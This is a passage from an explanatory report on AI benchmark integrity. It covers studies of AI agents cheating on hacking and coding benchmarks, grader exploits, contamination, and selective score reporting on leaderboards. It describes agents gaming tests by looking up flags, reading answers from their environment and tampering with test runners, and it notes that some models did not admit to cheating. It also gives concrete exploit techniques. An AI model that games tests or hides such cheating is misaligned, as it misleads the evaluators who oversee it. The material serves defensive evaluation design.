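*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, lets us check the three rules against honest results. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string called a flag. The models could search the web. Each model attempted every task three times: once without any rule against cheating, once with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a stern warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person settled disputed cases.

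Without a rule, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% with no sign of cheating. They cheated in 78 of their 210 passes, and 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. In nearly all the attempts, they searched the web for solutions. In others, they looked for the answer in the test environment's files.

| | No rule | Instruction | Stern warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
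| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The bottom row shows that many models could solve tasks on which they had cheated, so counting cheating as failure understated their average ability by eight to ten points. Discarding every attempt to cheat from all the runs without a rule would have given 132 / 339 = 39%, which is slightly too high but, in this case, closer to the honest results.

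The averages don't show how widely the models differ. The table below applies the three rules to four models' results from the runs without a rule. It also shows the share of tasks each model solved honestly after the plain instruction.

| Model | Success | Discarded | Failure | Honest, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 100% | 35% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 83% | 65% | 74% |
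| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 20% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 52% | 50% | 30% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 tasks and solved the other eight, so discarding the cheating attempts gives it a perfect score based on a third of the test. Counting them as failures puts it 30 points behind GPT-5.5. After the instruction, it solved 20 tasks to GPT-5.5's 17, and neither model had a cheated pass. For Qwen 3.6 Max, however, counting the attempts as failures came closest. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so only the largest gaps in the table are informative.

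Even with the stern warning, eight models still had at least one cheated pass. Web searches fell sharply, but attempts to find the answer in the test environment rose slightly, from 15 tasks to 20. Instructions don't work equally well on every benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that a prompt about valid methods reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a base rate above 50%. A ban on looking up solutions may be easier to follow than a general reminder about validity.

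### Why measured cheating rates differ

CAISI had found far less cheating on the same benchmark, reporting in November 2025 that at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs contained a solution obtained by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up later versions of the code and 0.2% for disabling checks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, the figure was 4.8%.

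Part of the gap comes from different denominators, since Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes and CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of its 506 runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

The two teams also defined cheating differently. CAISI counted a run as cheated only if cheating had produced the solution. Dreadnode marked a pass as cheated if the transcript showed any attempt, such as a search for the name of the competition a puzzle came from, even if the model might have solved the task without it. Its 26.1% is therefore a conservative estimate of the success rate without cheating.

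The models also differed. CAISI reviewed old logs, many from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them dedicated web search tools. CAISI found only four successful cheats on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which were the more recent and capable models in its set. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess a flag at least once.

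Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have suppressed cheating with built-in rules. That can't explain much of the gap with CAISI, which admits that its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted to cheat on its hacking tasks. Each model did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds, since AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

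Benchmarks built to tempt agents to cheat produce the highest cheating rates. On BAITBENCH, they range from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. *CheatBench* (2026), by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants opportunities to cheat in ten categories of assignment. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. These figures help compare models, but they don't show how often cheating would inflate scores on an ordinary benchmark.

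### Are newer models cheating less?

Some recent models appear to cheat less than earlier ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited results on five agent benchmarks and found that confirmed violations generally became more frequent with each release, until the trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The largest drops were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. However, the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to old versions of the code, which may account for part of the change. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones.

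CheatBench's figures suggest that the improvement hasn't reached every developer. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, rates could rise or fall with any release, so an evaluator can't assume that last year's rate still holds.

A lower measured rate could also mean that models have become better at evading detection. For this reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. *CheatBench* cautions more narrowly that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted for it.

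### Choosing a rule

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating the rules in the task and enforcing them. If violations are rare, it suggests that evaluators find the runs that broke the rules by hand and discard them. If violations are common and affect many tasks, it suggests adding an AI judge to the scoring system to mark those runs as failures.

Counting cheating runs as failures also creates better incentives than discarding them. If the evaluator discards them, a system that would fail a task honestly does better to cheat, because an honest failure lowers its average and a discarded run doesn't. Counting the run as a failure removes that advantage, but a system that is unlikely to solve the task can still gain by cheating. If it has a 5% chance of solving the task honestly and its cheating goes undetected 10% of the time, cheating doubles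 its expected score. A deduction for each detected cheat would discourage this, just as a penalty for errors discourages guessing. But the score would then mix capability with honesty, so it is better to publish the cheating rate separately.

The failure rule depends on accurate detection, because a false alarm takes credit away from honest work. AI reviewers at CAISI raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles until staff gave the reviewers the intended solutions. A person should therefore check flagged runs before they affect a published score.

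The best remedy is to close the loophole, or at least forbid it, and run the affected tasks again, as PERFOPT-Bench did with six of its seven exploited results. The evaluator then has a measurement in place of the assumptions behind the three rules. To be fair to the other systems, the evaluator should rerun those tasks for all of them under the same conditions. If a rerun is impossible, the scores under the failure and success rules give a range. If that range is as wide as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator should publish both ends and not rank the system.

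## Testing the tasks and the grader for exploits before release

A designer who closes the loopholes before release has fewer cheating runs to score afterwards. The audit can go in this order:

1. Run systems that do nothing, answer at random or always give the same answer. They should score zero, or whatever chance predicts.
2. Check whether a system can reach the answers during the test or could have seen them in training.
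3. Check whether anything a system produces can change how the grader works.
4. Have an AI agent search for exploits.
5. Repair what it finds and attack again, until fresh attacks fail.
6. Confirm that correct solutions still pass.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases in which AI agents earned credit without doing the task. They sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

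| Flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online |
| Running submitted code | The grader executes text that the agent wrote |
| Open AI judge | The judge can mistake part of an answer for instructions |
| Loose matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains the right words |
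| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some paths give credit without checking the work |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a report that the agent could have forged |
| Needless permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

Their checklist for designers turns these classes into 30 yes-or-no questions. Some of the flaws do little harm by themselves. Internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful online.

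### Systems that should fail

One check on the list is to submit an empty reply to every task. If an empty reply earns any credit, the scoring logic has a gap. On one benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent that returned an empty reply passed 38% of the tasks and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so leaving everything unchanged counted as success. A designer can fix this by also requiring the agent to explain the refusal to the customer.

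Testers can run a system that answers at random to check that it scores at the chance level. On 200 questions with four options, it should score about 25%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so a score of 35% suggests a fault. A system that always picks the same letter scores that letter's share of the answer key. If C is correct for 70 of the 200 questions, always answering C scores 35%.

An agent can also exploit the grading of open answers by giving a single reply that covers many possibilities. Wang and colleagues found that one fixed list of common short answers would earn credit on many tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of work on websites. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset, but the grader only checks that the right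 number appears somewhere in a file. An agent passed by writing a file with every number below ten million.

The designer also needs to run a submission that should pass. Houlamy and colleagues ran the reference solutions of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects, and excluded two tasks because the solutions failed the benchmarks' own tests. They also tried plausible but wrong solutions, which are a harder test for a grader than an empty reply.

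### Answers within reach

Software tasks often come from real projects that have already fixed the problem, so the project's history may contain the solution. The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from such histories. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

Removing one online copy of a task's answer may not be enough. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a task in which agents had to reconstruct a robot's description from its parts. Three models found the published description, each in a different online repository. The fix therefore blocked all internet access rather than particular addresses. Each model then had three attempts, and only one of the nine passed, so the earlier passes were little evidence of whether the models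 could do the work.

### Detecting contamination

Contamination happens in training, so blocking access during the test can't prevent it. The developer can search the training data for the benchmark's text, but outsiders usually can't, so they have to infer contamination from scores.

One method is to change the names, numbers and wording in the tasks so that a memorised answer no longer fits. In the earlier GPQA-Diamond example, the system that had memorised 30 of the 198 answers would drop from 76% to about 61% on equally hard rewritten questions. A leak of five answers, worth 2.5 points, would not stand out if chance alone changed the result on 20 of the 198 questions, because the standard error of the difference would be √20 / 198, or 2.3 points.

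The other method is to compare the system's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ends. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Luck can't explain a gap that large, but the newer problems might have been harder.

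A second system with an earlier cutoff helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose system A's training data ends in January and system B's in July:

| | Tasks from February to June | Tasks from August onwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| System B | 68% | 50% | 18 points |

System A could not have seen any of the tasks in training, so its 6-point drop suggests that the later tasks are harder. If they are harder by the same amount for B, the other 12 points of B's drop suggest contamination. Newly written tasks need the same check, because a set that is slightly harder than the original lowers every system's score, as may have happened with the new ImageNet pictures.

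### What private test sets prevent

If the designer never publishes the tasks and answers, developers can't easily train on them and agents can't look them up. However, evaluators who test a model through a company's online service have to send the company the full text of every task. Truong and colleagues point out that the company can record the tasks, which may then end up in later training data. Students remember much less of an exam than a company can record, so a private AI benchmark needs stricter protection than a school test. Evaluators can avoid this leak by running the model on their own machines, but only if the developer gives them a copy.

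Private tasks also don't stop developers from tuning a system by submitting it repeatedly. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, limits this by giving feedback on one part of the data during the competition and ranking entrants on a hidden part at the end.

Hiding the answers doesn't fix a weak test either. Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attack their tasks without seeing the answers or the grading code. Of 139 completed attempts, 14 passed because the original tests were too loose, and another seven passed with answers that were already public.

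Truong and colleagues support private content mainly with economic models, one of which concerns hidden weights. Suppose a benchmark measures two skills, and its designer announces that a coin toss will decide whether they are weighted 80/20 or 20/80. A developer who improves only one skill, by 10 points, raises the overall score by either 8 or 2 points, while one who improves each skill by 5 points raises it by 5 for certain. A developer who dislikes risk will therefore improve both. In the model, hiding the weights can work better than publishing fixed ones if developers also know more than the designer about their own strengths.

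Outsiders can't check secret tasks. A faulty question may stay in use for years, and a company that sells services to the developers it tests has a conflict of interest that nobody else can examine. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the content private but publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this to the SAT, an American college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

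They count the rule for matching answers to the key as private content. Houlamy and colleagues designed their framework so that only the protected test data, such as the expected answers, and a random number for each run have to stay secret. Publishing the grading code is better where the design allows it, because other people can then look for mistakes in it.

### Keeping the grader out of the agent's control

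A benchmark has to run the agent's code to grade most software tasks, and that code can interfere with the tests. SWE-bench applies the agent's changes in the same environment where the tests run. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent could add a nine-line file that makes the testing program report every test as passed. A stronger barrier around the environment wouldn't prevent this, because the agent uses only the access that the benchmark gives it.

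SplitBench, a framework built by Houlamy and colleagues, separates running the tests from judging the results. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. A separate program holds the expected answers and compares them with the outputs. Even if the agent's code takes over the test environment, it can't record a pass or read the answers.

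AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks to this framework, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The old and new graders gave the same verdict in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The team left out four tasks because those tasks set speed targets, so a benchmark that scores speedups would need a separate way to protect its timing measurements.

During the conversion, agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is good evidence that those graders were exploitable. SplitBench accepted none, but this is weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because the team approved a conversion only once it rejected every attack written for it.

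The later test with Claude Opus 5.5 was more independent. It included attempts in which the attacker could read the grading code but not the protected answers. Across both kinds of attempt, 64 of 307 passed without solving the task. None used a flaw in SplitBench itself, although the attacker was told not to try breaking out of its environment. Of the 64, 47 passed because the original tests were loose and 12 because the answers were public. In three others, the agent's code produced the expected results without the feature the task asked for. The remaining two passed because of mistakes in the conversion, one of which was a comment in the grading code that contained the answer.

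### An agent that searches for exploits

Wang and colleagues automated their checklist in a tool called BenchJack, which guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for the eight kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit that it keeps improving to raise the score. The agent must start the unmodified benchmark in the official way, and the exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

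BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, the exploit worked on only one subset. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Poor isolation and trust in forged reports were the most common causes of the high scores, because either can expose every task at once.

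An exploit search gives only a lower limit on the score that exploits can reach. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld in April. By May, BenchJack scored above 90% on the same benchmark.

### Nearly everything, or one task in six?

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) found far fewer exploitable tasks. The researchers told three models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. An AI judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits, which affected 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

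Both studies included the same 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. BenchJack could exploit nearly all the tasks, while Zhong and colleagues counted 13 exploitable ones. Much of the difference is probably because BenchJack reads the grading code, while the models in the June audit had only the task description and the working environment.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the June audit, three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The model found an exploit on 37% of the tasks when it couldn't see the grader and on 95% when it could read the grader's code.

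Access to the grader helps in finding exploits. On KernelBench, the set of graphics-processor tasks used by Sakana AI, an agent that could read the grader slowed down the reference code. Because the speedup was a ratio, this gave the agent a reported speedup of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts without access to the grader found this trick.

The studies also searched for exploits differently. BenchJack looks for one exploit that works across a benchmark, so a single flaw in shared software can make every task count as exploitable. Zhong and colleagues had the models attack each task separately and counted a task as exploitable only if a model found a shortcut for it.

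The 16% figure is uncertain. In October, Zeng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the June paper, gave the totals as 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, and 47 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Both papers report the same models and the same 3,632 exploit runs, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks that appear in several benchmarks, rather than from new attacks.

### What models exploit without instructions

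Both audits told the attacker to cheat. To learn which flaws have affected real scores, an evaluator has to read ordinary runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* examined 3,810 ordinary runs that passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where BenchJack could obtain a near-perfect score, GPT-5.6 Sol had used an exploit on 71 of the 104 tasks it passed, while GPT-6 Astra had used one on none of the 96 it passed. Unequal access may explain part of the difference, but Astra's result shows that an exploitable benchmark doesn't always produce inflated scores.

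The same audit found undeserved passes that involved no exploit. In one, the agent wrote all seven tests the task required but put them in the wrong file, and the grader gave it full credit. A search for cheating would miss such cases, so the designer should also read a sample of ordinary passes and compare them with the task's requirements.

### Repairing and attacking again

Rerunning a known exploit after a repair shows only whether the repair blocks that exploit. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair removed the solution from the project's history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The recorded exploit failed, but one of seven new attempts by agents found the copy. After the maintainers deleted it, none of four more attempts accessed the hidden material, and one passed honestly.

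Wang and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because the agent and the tests still shared an environment, and separating them requires a redesign.

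The team then put the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro) through three rounds of repairs and new attacks. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, so a different attacker might still succeed.

Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which one agent looks for an exploit, another repairs the grader, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. All the agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, but the one looking for exploits could read the grader. The team then tested the repairs with stronger attackers. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks before the repairs and in none afterwards. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, its success rate fell from 39% to 17%. When it had hints about published exploits,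 the rate fell only from 50% to 39%, so the repairs worked less well against exploits that people had discovered.

### Correct solutions that no longer pass

Repairing a grader to block exploits can also make it reject honest solutions, as happened in the KernelBench loop. To save time, the researchers checked each repair there with a single reference solution instead of a solver. The final grader stopped every test attack, but it also failed every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The repairs had blocked a standard way of submitting graphics code that the reference solution didn't use. After the researchers had these defences relaxed, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed.

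Even on Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as solver, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program. The repaired grader compared a step of the calculation with a reference, which caught faked results but also rejected programs that used a slightly different but valid method. Such a repair can change a ranking if one system favours the reference method and another doesn't. Some of the lost passes may have been wrong solutions that the old tests accepted, so a designer should read them before loosening the grader.

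Zeng and colleagues reduced this cost with a separate grading environment and three checks on every repair. A reviewer confirms that the task still means the same thing, the grader has to accept a collection of known correct solutions, and a solver attempts the task afresh. The results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks show what each part contributes:

| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks by an agent that can read the grader |
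|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Separate environment | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| Separate environment and 15 rounds of repairs | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |
| The same, without the three checks | 71% | 8% | 5% | 58% |

The last four columns are shares of attempts. The checks saved 20 percentage points of honest passes but let through slightly more attacks. Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits but hardly hindered an attacker that could read the grader. Even after 15 rounds, that attacker succeeded in nearly two-thirds of its attempts, so designers shouldn't treat a repaired benchmark as secure against a capable agent that knows how the grader works.

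The fresh attempts can reveal problems that stored solutions miss. After one repair, a grader accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but failed a new one because the grader no longer received a file it needed. A designer can estimate the remaining risk from the number of different correct solutions tried. A grader that rejects 10% of correct work has a 4% chance of accepting 30 randomly chosen correct solutions in a row, so 30 acceptances are weak evidence against rejection rates below 10%. Ruling out a 3% rejection rate with similar confidence takes about 100 solutions.

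## Publishing results so that selection does not inflate them

A benchmark with sound tasks and a secure grader can still mislead readers if developers test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. That result is partly luck, and luck contributes more to it as developers test more versions.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and their measured scores vary normally and independently around the same true value. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above that value. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰ = 50%, so half the time the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. In general, the best of N scores exceeds the true value on average by

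gain = a × σ,

where σ is the standard error of a single score and a depends only on N.

| Variants tested | a | Question set, σ = 3 points | Arena, 1,000 votes each | Arena, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 17 | 10 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 5.9 | 22 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 | 25 | 14 |

The third column uses the standard error of about 3 points calculated earlier for GPQA-Diamond. On Arena, n votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of roughly 2/√n in log-odds, or 347/√n rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

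Variants that answer the same questions share some of their error, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. Picking the best variant inflates the reported score only through the error they don't share. If half the error variance is common to all ten variants, the best one gains 3.3 points instead of 4.6.

Variants usually differ in quality too, so picking the highest-scoring one also finds a better model. Suppose their true Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes, which gives its measured rating a standard error of 11 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 11²) = 15 points, and the highest of 25 is about 29 points above the average. By the reliability formula from the first section, only 45% of that lead, or 13 points, is real.

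A reader who knows how many variants the developer tried can make this correction, but developers rarely publish the number. A better remedy is to test the chosen variant again on fresh questions or votes and publish only the second result, because the luck that helped the variant win the first test does not affect the second.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers were selecting results this way on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sources covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025, including models' answers about their own identity.

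"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. No academic laboratory had any. A developer could see how its variants did, then withdraw them without ever publishing their scores.

Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models rarely appeared there. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Cohere had considered two different versions of a larger model about equally good, but they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

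LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. The gap is indeed consistent with noise, since two identical models with a standard error of about 11 points each will differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer exploits this noise by publishing the better result, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

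LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the original plot only showed numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose width the researchers had chosen. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table above.

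A technical note on the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. On this view, helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument holds if the aim is to find the model with the most votes. But a developer that selects by votes also selects for length, formatting and anything else that voters like. It also has an advantage over a rival that submits only once. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, this advantage let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

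LMArena also argued that the bias from luck fades as new visitors vote. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces an 11-point bias only to about 7 points. Counting only votes cast after the developer has made its choice would remove the bias at once.

Singh and colleagues proposed that LMArena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to, say, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the selective publication of scores. He pointed out that the public could also have used the withdrawn scores to see how well each company was doing.

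Arena's April 2026 policy goes further than LMArena's promise by marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. However, developers still get the results in private and can withdraw the variants they don't want. For models that are already public, nobody can stop testing once it begins, and Arena publishes the score.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

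Singh and colleagues also objected that the site showed some companies' models more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

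LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put it at 40.9%. The two open groups in *The Leaderboard Illusion* add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the data. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Extra votes make a rating more precise without raising it, but they also give the developer data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, while developers whose models run on someone else's service can request only 20% of the data involving their models.

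Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data to measure how much such data helps. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while scores on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't represent the live site. Arena-Hard's rankings closely match Arena's, which weakens that reply, but the two might not match for a model trained on Arena data.

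Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Its official list of retired models had only 47 names. This matters because Bradley-Terry ratings depend on comparisons that connect all the models. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it has retired.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, wrote in a post that Willison reproduced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version was in second place. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

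Luck probably explains little of the gap, because these were different models. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so readers could not have told from the corrected rank how much lower the released model would rank.

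The released model may be better than its 32nd place suggests. The Decoder cautions that models' scores often differed only slightly, and that the same ranking put an older Qwen model above popular Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 it tracked at release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Al-Dahle attributed the uneven quality that users reported to online services that were still adjusting their configurations, and he denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta, so his account needs some caution.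 But it fits the launch post's mention of a separate chat version and doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which concerned training data.

A developer that reports scores from different models on different benchmarks can make them look like the scores of a single model. Suppose one variant scores 80 on conversation and 50 on mathematics, and another scores 60 and 70. A table with the best result in each column shows 80 and 70, although neither variant achieves both.

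### A leaderboard that reveals less

Developers can also use a leaderboard's feedback to fit a model to the test data. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 400 sets of random guesses. They reverse all the answers in any set that scores below 50%, then combine the 400 sets by majority vote. Each set now matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and these small advantages add up to a combined score of about 69%. On new questions, without that feedback, they would score about 50%.

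Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives away much less information. Before the contest, the organiser chooses a step η. For a score where higher is better, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Measure each new submission on the hidden test data, but don't show the result.
2. If the team has no published score yet, or if the new result exceeds its published best by more than η, round the new result to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
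3. Otherwise, show the old published score again.

With a step of 2 points, a team's first five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured score | Needed for a new score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8 | nothing | 62 |
| 2 | 62.9 | more than 64 | 62 |
| 3 | 60.2 | more than 64 | 62 |
| 4 | 64.6 | more than 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 65.7 | more than 66 | 64 |

The team can't tell that its second submission did better than its third, so it can't build on a difference that may be noise. Suppose the step is 5 points and the first random submission in the guessing attack gets a published score of 50%. Each later random submission has less than one chance in a thousand of exceeding 55%, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

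Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the published best score stays close to the true quality of the best submission so far, even if the team adapts to everything it sees. For k submissions and n test questions, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so thousands more increase the error only slightly. But halving the error takes roughly eight times as many test questions, whereas four times as many would be enough if the submissions were fixed in advance.

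The mechanism also hides real progress, because the fifth submission may be better than the fourth and still earn the team no credit. Blum and Hardt offer a version that automatically sets the step to about one standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best. They report that the mechanism gave useful results on entries from a real Kaggle competition.

The Ladder doesn't remove luck from the score it publishes, because a submission that barely clears the step may have done so partly by luck. The organiser should still rank the finalists on untouched data, as Kaggle does. The organiser also has to stop developers from entering under several names, since each name would get its own feedback.

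### Choosing the test conditions

A developer with only one model can still choose among test conditions. Three prompts, two harnesses and four reasoning settings make 24 combinations. If the combinations are equally good and their errors are independent, publishing only the highest score inflates the result by almost two standard errors, as much as if the developer had picked the best of 24 equally good variants of the model.

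Some test conditions change a score by much more than noise does. Artificial Analysis originally rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, its overall index rose from 36 to 43 for Llama 4 Scout but only from 49 to 50 for the larger Llama 4 Maverick, The Decoder reports. The old rule had penalised Scout mostly for how it worded its answers, so the change probably made the comparison fairer.

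The largest recent example is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long game. ARC Prize published both results on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the set-up, not from progress over time.

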